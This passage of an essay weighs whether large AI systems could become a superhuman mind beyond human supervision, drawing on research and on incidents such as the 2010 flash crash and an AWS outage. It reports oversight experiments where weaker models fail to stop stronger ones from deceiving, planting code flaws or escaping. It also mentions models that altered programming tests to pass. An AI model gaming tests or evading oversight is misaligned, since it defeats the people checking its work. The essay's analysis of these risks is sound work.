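*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports using its method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The connections carried two to five gigabits a second, which existing links between data centres can manage. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198.

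The researchers also simulated failures in very large systems. If each chip fails about once a year, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. When every chip had to wait for all the others, the simulated system spent only 27% of its time on useful work. Software that could continue without the failed chips raised this to 58%, and dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised it to 88%.

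So a system can become less fragile as it grows if its parts depend less on one another. But the 1.2 million chips were simulated, and the real experiments used thousands. Models trained with the new method matched conventionally trained ones at sizes up to nine billion parameters, but that doesn't guarantee the same result for models a hundred times larger.

Communicating less often also makes the system worse at combining what the copies have learned, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026). *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly after each exchange instead of making them identical. In its experiments, training went about as well as with DiLoCo and tolerated communication failures better.

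These methods weaken the argument that a large AI has to come from one place, because they spread out its training. But training a model in four regions doesn't turn those regions into one mind, and the finished model may fit in a single building.

It also matters who owns the sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a company that connects its own data centres and a community that trains a model together over the internet. The company's managers can stop its training run, but a community's run may have no one in charge. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, finds that training over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible even for the largest models. But Epoch AI thinks communities are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the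 leading companies this decade.

### Electricity and heat

A more immediate reason for companies to spread training out is that one place may not have enough electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, xAI had built a 350-megawatt data centre in Memphis and planned to expand it to 1,500 megawatts. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 240 megawatts, with plans for 1,200. At its planned size, each would use about as much power as one of the world's largest aluminium smelters.

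A site that draws 350 megawatts all year uses about three terawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch AI also sketched a training run that would draw 10,000 megawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. If it ran for a year, it would use about 88 terawatt-hours, or roughly 0.3% of the world's annual electricity generation. The world could supply that much, but Transformer reports that even 5,000 megawatts is difficult to provide at a single site in the United States, and that spreading the demand over several counties or states makes it easier. Epoch AI still expects companies to build single sites of several thousand megawatts before they adopt decentralised training.

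Better chips could do more with the same electricity. At full power an H100 uses about 700 watts, or 3.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. The energy for one H100 operation could therefore, in theory, erase about 120 million bits.

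An operation erases more than one bit, because the chip discards many intermediate results. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the chip still uses about 120,000 times the minimum energy, so Landauer's limit does not prevent a much larger system for now. A computer could avoid most of this energy use by not erasing information, although Sandberg notes that it would still have to erase some to correct errors.

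The brain, a more modest comparison, runs on about 20 watts, so on Carlsmith's central estimate it is about 17 times as efficient as an H100. Physical systems can therefore be more efficient than today's chips, but engineers don't know how to build one that matches the brain.

All this electricity ends up as heat, which the system has to get rid of. If we double the width of a solid ball of chips, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface to lose it from. Sandberg calculated the size at which such a ball would reach about 1,000 kelvin, or 730 °C, if it could lose heat only by radiating it from its surface. The radius is 170 kilometres if the ball produces one watt of heat per cubic metre, and 170 metres if it produces a thousand.

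Real data centres pump air and water past their chips, so this limit doesn't apply to them. But the pipes and gaps take up space and lengthen the connections between chips, so designers have to trade shorter delays against easier cooling.

### How much room the limits leave

None of these limits rules out a superhuman machine. Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, more than 10<sup>35</sup> times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Such a computer would be impractical because it would run at about a billion degrees, but practical chips could improve enormously and still remain far below this limit.

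Even Lloyd's computer, which would be only about the size of a large bottle of water, has a latency problem. Each of its bits can change about 10<sup>19</sup> times a second, while a signal takes around a billionth of a second to cross the machine. A bit could therefore change ten billion times before a signal got across, so the computer would have to do most of its work in parallel.

A superhuman system may not need to be very large. By Sandberg's figures, a signal takes about a millisecond to cross the brain, and a signal in optical fibre can travel 200 kilometres in that time. A system the size of a city could therefore exchange information internally at least as quickly as a brain does, and one the size of a building could do so much faster. If superhuman capability requires only the right software and a few hundred thousand chips, a single site has room for it. We don't know whether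 that would be enough, but the speed of light is no reason to think that one site is too small.

A system could also consist of many copies that think separately and send one another messages. If a copy takes ten seconds to write a message to another on the opposite side of the world, the 100-millisecond delay adds only 1% to the time. People run international companies with delays of hours, so AI systems could presumably manage with a tenth of a second.

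The copies would be closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to a single mind. They would have the problems of any large organisation, which have little to do with the speed of light.

Making more copies wouldn't take long either. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A connection of five gigabits per second could transfer it to another continent in about 27 minutes. Running it there would require suitable chips and enough electricity, which are much harder to supply than a copy of the model.

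Physics therefore limits the claim about a superhuman mind mainly when the mind is worldwide, because a single system can't span the planet and also act as a unit at electronic speed. This is a problem for the idea of Google's whole network thinking like one enormous, very fast brain. It is much less of a problem for Schneider's global brain, which can include many parts that do different jobs at different speeds.

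No comparable limit applies to the claim about supervision. Billions of answers to different people can be independent jobs, so a company can produce more of them without being limited by Amdahl's law or the distance between data centres. It can keep adding chips while the number of human reviewers stays the same.

Latency hardly affects whether anyone could stop a widespread system, because an order to shut down can also cross the world in a tenth of a second. The need for chips and electricity matters more, because every copy has to run somewhere, and a data centre that uses as much power as an aluminium smelter is hard to hide. A smaller model that runs on ordinary computers would be much harder to find, and physics doesn't prevent people from making millions of copies of it.

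## Controlled experiments: what happens as models and groups of agents get larger

A company with more computers can train a larger model, let its existing model work longer on each problem, or run more copies of it. In experiments, these have different effects on the mistakes AI systems make and on how easily anyone can catch those mistakes, although all three count as size in the popular claim.

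### Scaling laws

By one measure, researchers can predict quite well what a larger model will gain. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe the standard finding that its prediction error falls smoothly as the model, its training data and the computation used in training grow. For the size of the model, this *scaling law* is roughly

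*L* ∝ *N*<sup>−α</sup>,

where *L* is the prediction error, *N* is the number of parameters, and α measures how quickly the error falls. If α were 0.1, a model ten times as large would have about 79% of the error, and one a hundred times as large would have about 63%. The improvement never stops, but each further step takes a model ten times as large as the last.

Particular abilities are harder to forecast. If a task has ten steps and all of them have to go right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability, and someone who knows only the prediction error may not expect it.

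Other things also always change along with size. Developers now train their leading models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and teach them to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These models usually do better when they can reason with more tokens.

### What researchers expected from scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI research with a survey of 475 people. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% of respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or surpass human cognition. If they were right, size alone is also unlikely to produce a superhuman mind.

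This is a survey of opinion, and the people who train the largest models were probably a small minority of respondents. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. The survey is also out of date in one important respect. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the researchers behind the study saw long-term planning as a basic weakness of current systems, along with the inability to learn continuously.

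Models have since become much better at long tasks. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks they can complete would grow about eighteenfold in the 18 months after the report. This progress makes the survey an unreliable guide to what AI can't do now. But the models behind the trend also relied on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so their success doesn't show that the survey's majority was wrong about size alone.

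### Consistent errors and erratic ones

A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high is easy to correct. One that reads 50 grams too high one time and 50 too low the next is just as inaccurate, but no fixed correction will help. Statisticians call the first kind of error *bias* and the second *variance*.

An AI that steadily pursued a goal its developers didn't intend, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, would have a large bias. An AI that did something different and senseless on each attempt would have a large variance. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know which kind of failure becomes more important as models grow and tasks get harder. They divided a model's error into

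error = bias² + variance

and defined *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. At 0, the model is wrong in the same way every time. At 1, all of its error is inconsistent.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models in several sizes. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. In most experiments, the researchers had each model answer every question at least 30 times to see how much its answers varied.

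The clearest result was that, in every setting, models made more erratic errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more erratic.

However, giving a model a larger budget for reasoning made its errors slightly less erratic, except with Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the larger budget helps a model go back and correct itself. So more processing by the same model doesn't necessarily make it erratic. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model has already gone wrong.

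The results for larger models are more mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become more erratic on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a model becomes less erratic in absolute terms. For example, if a small model has an error of 10, of which 4 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 5, of which 3 is variance, incoherence rises from 40% to 60% even though variance falls.

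Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models' ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to move towards it consistently.

Running extra copies of a model had the most predictable effect. The researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten left about a tenth of it. The bias stayed the same. Averaging can therefore cancel out random mistakes but not mistakes that all the copies share. It also can't undo an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

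Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue the wrong goal consistently. If they're right, the popular picture of a vast machine with its own plan is misleading. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will dominate as models improve. The models Soares described, which changed programming tests to make them easier to pass, may be an early example. The comparison between model sizes also stopped at 32 billion parameters, and the experiments didn't establish why longer attempts go wrong.

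Erratic failures would be no easier to supervise. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in a thousand attempts. A tester who tries the task ten times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then use the agent a million times, it will do something harmful about a thousand times.

### When more agents help

Averaging is the simplest way to use many copies. They can also divide up a job, discuss it or work under a manager. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their results together. In the second, a central agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated with one another. The fourth combined central control with some direct discussion.

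The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They gave a team about the same total computing budget as a lone agent, so each member of a larger team had less. The table shows how much the best and worst kinds of team changed the success rate, as a percentage of the lone agent's rate.

| Task | Lone agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
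|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Using a team had almost no effect on average (−0.3%), but the effect varied enormously between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the news about a merger while another studies the companies' filings and a third considers the effect on their operations. Making a wall in Minecraft takes a lone agent three steps: it looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

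Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents usually stop being worthwhile once a lone agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This was their most robust finding, but it had an exception in the office tasks, where the lone agent succeeded 63% of the time and the debating team still did slightly better. Their full formula explains only about 37% of the variation in results, and six sets of tasks are not many to generalise from.

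Coordination gets expensive quickly. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns a team takes to

*T* = 2.72(*n* + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>,

where *n* is the number of agents. For large teams, doubling the number of agents more than triples the number of turns. A lone agent took about 7 turns, and the formula predicts about 157 for a team of ten. Much of this work consists of agents telling one another what they have done. With a fixed budget, each agent soon has too little left for the task itself. Kim and colleagues put the practical limit at three or four agents, although in a separate test Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

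These experiments don't show that large groups must fail, because they divided a fixed budget among the agents, and the owner of a worldwide network could increase the total. The largest team had nine agents, and Kim and colleagues say it is an open question whether much larger groups would organise themselves usefully. But the results are evidence against the idea that connecting more agents is enough by itself. In Minecraft, the connected agents did much worse than a lone agent with the same model and tools.

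### Comparing groups with a fair alternative

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from teams of agents. A summary can't contain more information about the right answer than the material it summarises. If one agent has all the material and uses it perfectly, a team whose members pass summaries to one another can at best match it. Real models don't use long or confusing material perfectly, so a team that divides it up sensibly may still do better.

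Tran and Kiela compared lone agents with teams on questions that require several facts, using three families of models and giving both the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 500 tokens, lone agents answered 39% of the questions correctly on average, and debating teams, the best type of team, answered 38%. With 100 tokens, lone agents answered 29% correctly and debating teams 37%, but Tran and Kiela say that budget was too small for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, a lone agent was the best system or statistically tied for best.

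Earlier studies often made teams of agents look better by comparing them with a single quick answer. A fairer test compares them with a vote among several answers from the same model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies with this in mind, including those by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. In one of the nine, single answers were right 67.0% of the time and debates among five agents 71.5%. But a simple vote among the same five agents before they debated was right 74.7% of the time, so using more copies of the model had improved accuracy and the debate had then reduced it.

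Across the nine studies, teams did not do better in 74% of the comparisons with repeated answers or a matched budget. This figure can't be generalised to all teams, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not choose the studies at random and six of them were sceptical audits. One of the other three found a gain of about two percentage points for teams at roughly equal cost.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions with four possible answers, showing each copy only part of the evidence. After debating, the copies were right 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. A larger model might do better, but the result illustrates a problem for the idea of a global brain, which is that a network can hold every fact needed for an answer without any part of it being able to put them together.

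### How errors spread through a group

Kim and colleagues report that teams of separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central checker amplified them 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the teams failed. Lone agents failed at 53.4% of their tasks, compared with 53.7% for centrally checked teams and 63.0% for separate teams, which is about 1.2 times the lone agents' rate.

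In the theoretical model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a group of n agents without a checker fails at most n times as often as one agent. Suppose each of four agents does a different part of a job and makes an error 1% of the time, and any undetected error ruins the result. The group then fails 3.9% of the time. If a checker catches three quarters of the errors, the failure rate falls to about 1%. The paper cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures as broadly consistent with its argument, but the teams in the main experiment had no more than four agents, so the model's limit would be 4 and the 17.2 figure must measure something else.

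According to Kim and colleagues, teams of agents that debated or had a central checker made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, where the answers are numbers and therefore fairly easy to check.

But in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, debate also produced false agreement. On a test of general knowledge, five copies of the model were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered separately. People naturally treat agreement as evidence that an answer is right, but a supervisor who investigates only when the agents disagree would miss far more errors after a debate than before it.

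Larger models may not resist this any better. A position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), reports that groups of large models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models remained more independent. It suggests that larger models explain themselves more persuasively, which makes the others more likely to defer to them. If this is right, it limits the benefit of the averaging that Hägele and colleagues tested. Averaging works when copies make mistakes independently, but copies that read one another's answers may all adopt the same mistake.

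### When the overseer is weaker

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well less capable AI can oversee more capable AI as the gap between them widens. Language models played four games in which one side acts as an overseer and the other tries to defeat it. The games involved identifying a deceptive player in a group, judging a debate, finding hidden flaws in code, and preventing an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

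The researchers compared the models using Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and its opponent's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

Each model had a separate rating for how well it played each side of each game. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. A 400-point lead means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

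With that gap between the overseer and its opponent, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in the deception game, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time in the debate game, so that result is not meaningfully better than the others. Success generally became less likely as the gap widened further.

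The researchers extrapolated these figures from lines fitted to the models' results rather than observing the success rates directly. The figures already reflect the best number of intermediate steps in *nested oversight*, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one.

Suppose skill at a game rises in step with general ability, and an overseer has an even chance against an opponent with 400 more points of general ability. Checking that opponent directly succeeds 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, each check succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time. Adding models makes each check easier because the gaps are smaller, but it also adds checks that can fail.

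The experiment also gives some reason for optimism. In three of the four games, greater general ability improved the overseer's play more than its opponent's, so oversight in those games could become more reliable if overseers improved as fast as the models they oversee. In the code game, greater ability helped the opponent more, but mainly because stronger models were more likely to produce a hidden flaw that worked. They were no better than weaker ones at getting a working flaw past the overseer.

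The games were also much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told the models to act as adversaries, and another AI decided whether the escape attempts had succeeded. Writing a plausible story about an escape is very different from carrying one out. The multi-step results assume that the steps are independent, but an intermediate model approved by mistake might then approve others like itself.

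The experiment links weaker oversight to a gap in capability, which usually widens when developers train a larger model and leave the overseer unchanged. Longer reasoning can also widen the gap if only the overseen model gets the extra time, but running a million copies of the same model does not.

More copies create more opportunities for oversight to fail. If an overseer stops 99% of harmful attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts will succeed. The owner can also run more copies of the overseer, which helps with the volume of work but not with weaknesses that all the copies share.

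Engels and colleagues make a similar calculation for a series of very powerful systems, each of which could permanently escape control if its oversight failed. If each system had a 1% chance of escaping, people would have about a 50% chance of still being in control after 69 systems. A better overseer or fewer systems would improve those odds.

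## Observations of very large systems: Google, markets, cloud networks and an agent network

The groups of agents in those experiments were small. Google's systems, the stock market and the big cloud networks have millions of parts, and all of them have had public failures. These failures are harder to interpret than an experiment, because nobody can rerun a stock market crash with half the computers. But the systems are much closer in size to those the popular claim is about.

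### Google's models

Google's AI models processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion a year later, and over 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026, about 330 times the 2024 figure. Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, gave these figures in *I/O 2026*. He added that 13 Google products have more than a billion users each, and five have more than three billion. AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users, and the Gemini chatbot had more than 900 million.

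The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objected to an earlier total in the same series, arguing that tokens measure computing effort, not how much people use a model or what they get out of it. Because newer models reason before they answer, even a greeting can trigger dozens of steps. One version of Gemini used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. If every request increased by that much, the monthly total would rise 17-fold without any new users.

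The later total has the same weakness. By Pichai's figures, outside developers account for about 19 billion tokens a minute, or roughly 820 trillion a month, which is a quarter of the total. Google's own programmers use over three trillion a day, about 3%. The rest could be almost any mixture of searches, chats, videos and hidden reasoning.

The growth in tokens doesn't explain the growth in ability either. Pichai says that Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of models, beats the older 3.1 Pro on almost all benchmarks, but that gain came from training a better model. Heavy use helped only indirectly. Pichai says Google's programmers used 3.5 Flash so much that they created a "feedback loop" for improving it. As for Schneider's "Alphabet Global Brain", putting Gemini into many of Google's services makes them more connected, but they are a long way from forming goals together.

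The figures are better evidence for the claim about supervision. A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute, about the normal pace for an adult, for 160 hours a month would get through 2.3 million words. Google's monthly tokens are equivalent to about 2.4 quadrillion words, so reading them all in a month would take about a billion people, or one in eight people alive. Reading the tokens from May 2024 would have taken about three million.

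This overstates the work, because many of the tokens are users' own documents or model reasoning that nobody sees. Even if only one token in a hundred belongs to an answer that someone reads, Google would need ten million reviewers, far more people than it employs.

Reading a random sample is much cheaper. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen answers and find no faults. If the true fault rate were *p*, the chance of this happening would be

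(1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>,

which is about 5% when *p* is 0.03%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is no higher than about 0.03%. At 150 words an answer, one person could do all the reading in 104 hours, however many answers Google gives.

However, if Google gives a billion answers a day, a fault rate of 0.03% means 300,000 faulty answers a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, or at most 1,000 faulty answers a day, the reviewers would have to read three million answers without finding a fault, which would take about 195 people a month.

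Sampling also works badly for faults that are concentrated in one place. If a model gives the wrong dose for one rare medicine and 200 people a day ask about it, a sample of 10,000 from that day's billion answers has only a 0.2% chance of including any of those 200. Testing questions about medicines separately would work better, but someone would have to think of medicines beforehand.

Google also looks for faults by releasing features in stages. Pichai announced that Gemini Spark, an agent that works in the background on a user's behalf, would go to trusted testers first and then to American subscribers on the most expensive plan a week later. This lets Google fix common faults while they affect few people, but a small group of testers will probably miss rare ones. If AI Overviews went wrong once in a million searches, its 2.5 billion users would see 2,500 faults after one search each.

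Users find faults that testers missed. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, days after users complained about absurd historical images, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. The feature came back about six months later. In May 2024, AI Overviews advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. Google kept the feature but stopped showing it for some kinds of search and made it rely less on jokes and forum posts.

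In both cases, Google failed to predict what its system would do but had no trouble changing it. The models run in Google's data centres, so the company could change what every user received without reaching copies elsewhere. We can't infer that Google could switch off Search as easily, which far more people depend on.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Google can take a few days to withdraw a picture generator because the pictures do little harm in the meantime. People have less time to react in stock markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell to almost 1,000 points (about 9%) below its previous close, and most of the fall took only minutes. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that the index then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. It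 ended the day 3.2% down.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the start of the crash to a fund manager that wanted to protect itself against falling share prices. The manager used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future value of the S&P 500 share index. The program was supposed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. According to passages quoted in Mother Jones (2010), it did this "without regard to price or time".

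A person selling this much would probably have slowed down when the price began to collapse. The program set its pace only by trading volume, which was misleading. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. The investigators called this "hot-potato" trading. Under a 9% rule, if 40,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 3,600 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by trading the same contracts among themselves, it sells 7,200, even though there are no new buyers.

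The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28 p.m., when an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program continued until 2:51.

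CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, replied that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini trading and that its safeguards had worked as designed. An SEC official acknowledged in a speech the puzzling fact that the program sold half of its contracts after 2:45, when the price was already recovering. Because this later selling didn't drive the price back down, the size of the sale can't be the whole explanation.

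But the 1.3% figure understates the sale's importance, because a contract that fast traders passed round ten times counts ten times in the day's volume. From 2:32 to 2:45, long-term sellers together sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, and the program's 35,000 sales were equivalent to about 44% of this. Long-term buyers took only about 50,000, which left 30,000 for other traders to absorb, and the high-frequency traders rarely held more than 3,000 between them. So I think the regulators' account is more convincing than CME's percentage suggests, although traders were already nervous and the program would not necessarily have caused a crash on its own.

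The trouble then spread to individual shares, where many firms' computers had stopped offering sensible prices. Sometimes the only offers left were ones that nobody had expected to be used. Schapiro mentioned a stock that opened above $40 and at one point traded for a penny. The CFTC and SEC counted over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel such trades, and according to the SEC they did so in 286 securities.

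Traders lost control of the market for about half an hour. They couldn't predict prices, and some had to withdraw because they couldn't direct their own programs safely. But the exchange could still stop trading, and a five-second pause was enough to help. No person could have understood the crash and decided to intervene that quickly, so the pause depended on a rule that people had written in advance.

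Some price swings end too quickly for even a five-second pause to help. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They suggested that crowds of trading programs were interacting too fast for people to take part.

Golub, Keane and Poon disputed this in 2012, in a study of similar crashes. They blamed most of the crashes on a type of order that lets one trader take a large number of offers on several exchanges at once, and on the regulations that allow it. If they are right, one large order can cause a swing by using up the available offers, even if programs don't react to one another. The two explanations call for different remedies, since regulators can ban a type of order more easily than they can predict how a crowd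 of programs will behave. Either way, people can only prevent these swings or repair the damage afterwards.

Regulators added more automatic halts after the 2010 crash. The whole-market halts that exchanges introduced after the 1987 crash hadn't taken effect, because the Dow fell by less than the required 10%. Within weeks, regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved by 10% in five minutes. In 2013 they began replacing this with a rule that blocks trades too far from a stock's recent average price, so a $40 stock can't trade for a penny. They also reduced the first threshold for a whole-market halt to 7%. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, exchanges halted the whole market four times for 15 minutes each.

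These halts work even if no one knows why prices are falling, just as the caretaker's master switch works whichever lamps are on. However, they force investors who urgently need to sell to wait, and they work only because trades pass through exchanges that have agreed to the same rules.

### The AWS failure of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and software to other companies, and much of the internet runs on it. In October 2025, a fault in its northern Virginia region disrupted services for more than 14 hours. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the fault disabled Signal, a messaging app, for hours.

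The fault began in the software that updates the addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the company keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for services like this one and updates them automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly makes a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect, so that if one fails, the others can keep working.

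On the night of 19 October, the copies got in one another's way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then suffered an unusual delay.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The other Enactor then began its usual clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that had just come into use.

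This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left every Enactor unable to apply another plan. Each program had followed its instructions, as the two booksellers' pricing programs had. The failure was possible only because AWS ran spare copies of the Enactor for safety, and one copy could overwrite another's work.

The fault occurred at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the source in 50 minutes and had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m. The repair exposed another problem, and this time size was part of the cause. Each physical server that AWS rents out has to check in regularly with a management program. The check-ins depended on DynamoDB, so many had lapsed during the outage. When the database came back, so many servers had to check in again at once that their requests timed out and went back into the queue, which kept the program busy without making progress.

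AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. After trying several remedies, its engineers reduced the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some management machines. By 5:28 a.m. every server had checked in. A backlog of network updates then caused some healthy equipment to fail its automatic health checks. The automation kept removing this equipment from service and putting it back until engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. Most services had recovered by 2:20 p.m., but AWS didn't finish repairing some customers' databases until early the next morning.

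The popular claim is that people would be unable to stop a machine, but in this outage they were unable to keep one running. The software couldn't repair itself, so the region depended on engineers who could improvise. Because the outage was an accident, it provides little evidence about whether AWS could shut down a region that resisted. The engineers' deliberate actions are better evidence. They turned off the automatic removal of equipment during the crisis, and afterwards disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until they could fix them.

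Customers' virtual computers that were already running kept running, but if their server's check-in had lapsed, AWS's management system couldn't change their state, including by shutting them down. For a few hours, some machines were working normally but couldn't be turned off in the usual way, because shutting them down depended on the part of the system that had failed. AWS could presumably still have cut the power to a server, but this would also have stopped every other customer's machines on it.

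An AWS fault also kept some database customers in every region of the world from logging in, because their software used a service in Virginia to check who they were. A system with machines on several continents can still depend on one place, which makes it easier to stop but increases the harm that stopping it would do.

### Moltbook

Google, AWS and the stock exchanges all employ staff to keep their systems under control. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, was meant to have only AI agents as users. Within days, its agents seemed to be founding a religion, inventing a secret language and declaring humanity obsolete, as if a worldwide network were becoming conscious.

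Moltbook was smaller than it seemed. It claimed 1.5 million agents, but Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts controlling them, an average of 88 each. Li adds that the site had left its database unsecured, so people could post as any agent. Studies of the posts and comments found far fewer active agents than the site claimed. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) counted 174,458 between January and March.

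Li tried to estimate how much of the activity came from people. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check the site. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at regular intervals, while a person's interventions would make the timing irregular. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. He judged the 54.8% of accounts with a ratio above 1 to be under human influence, the 15.3% below 0.5 to be autonomous, and the rest to be unclear. None of the six most famous phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous account.

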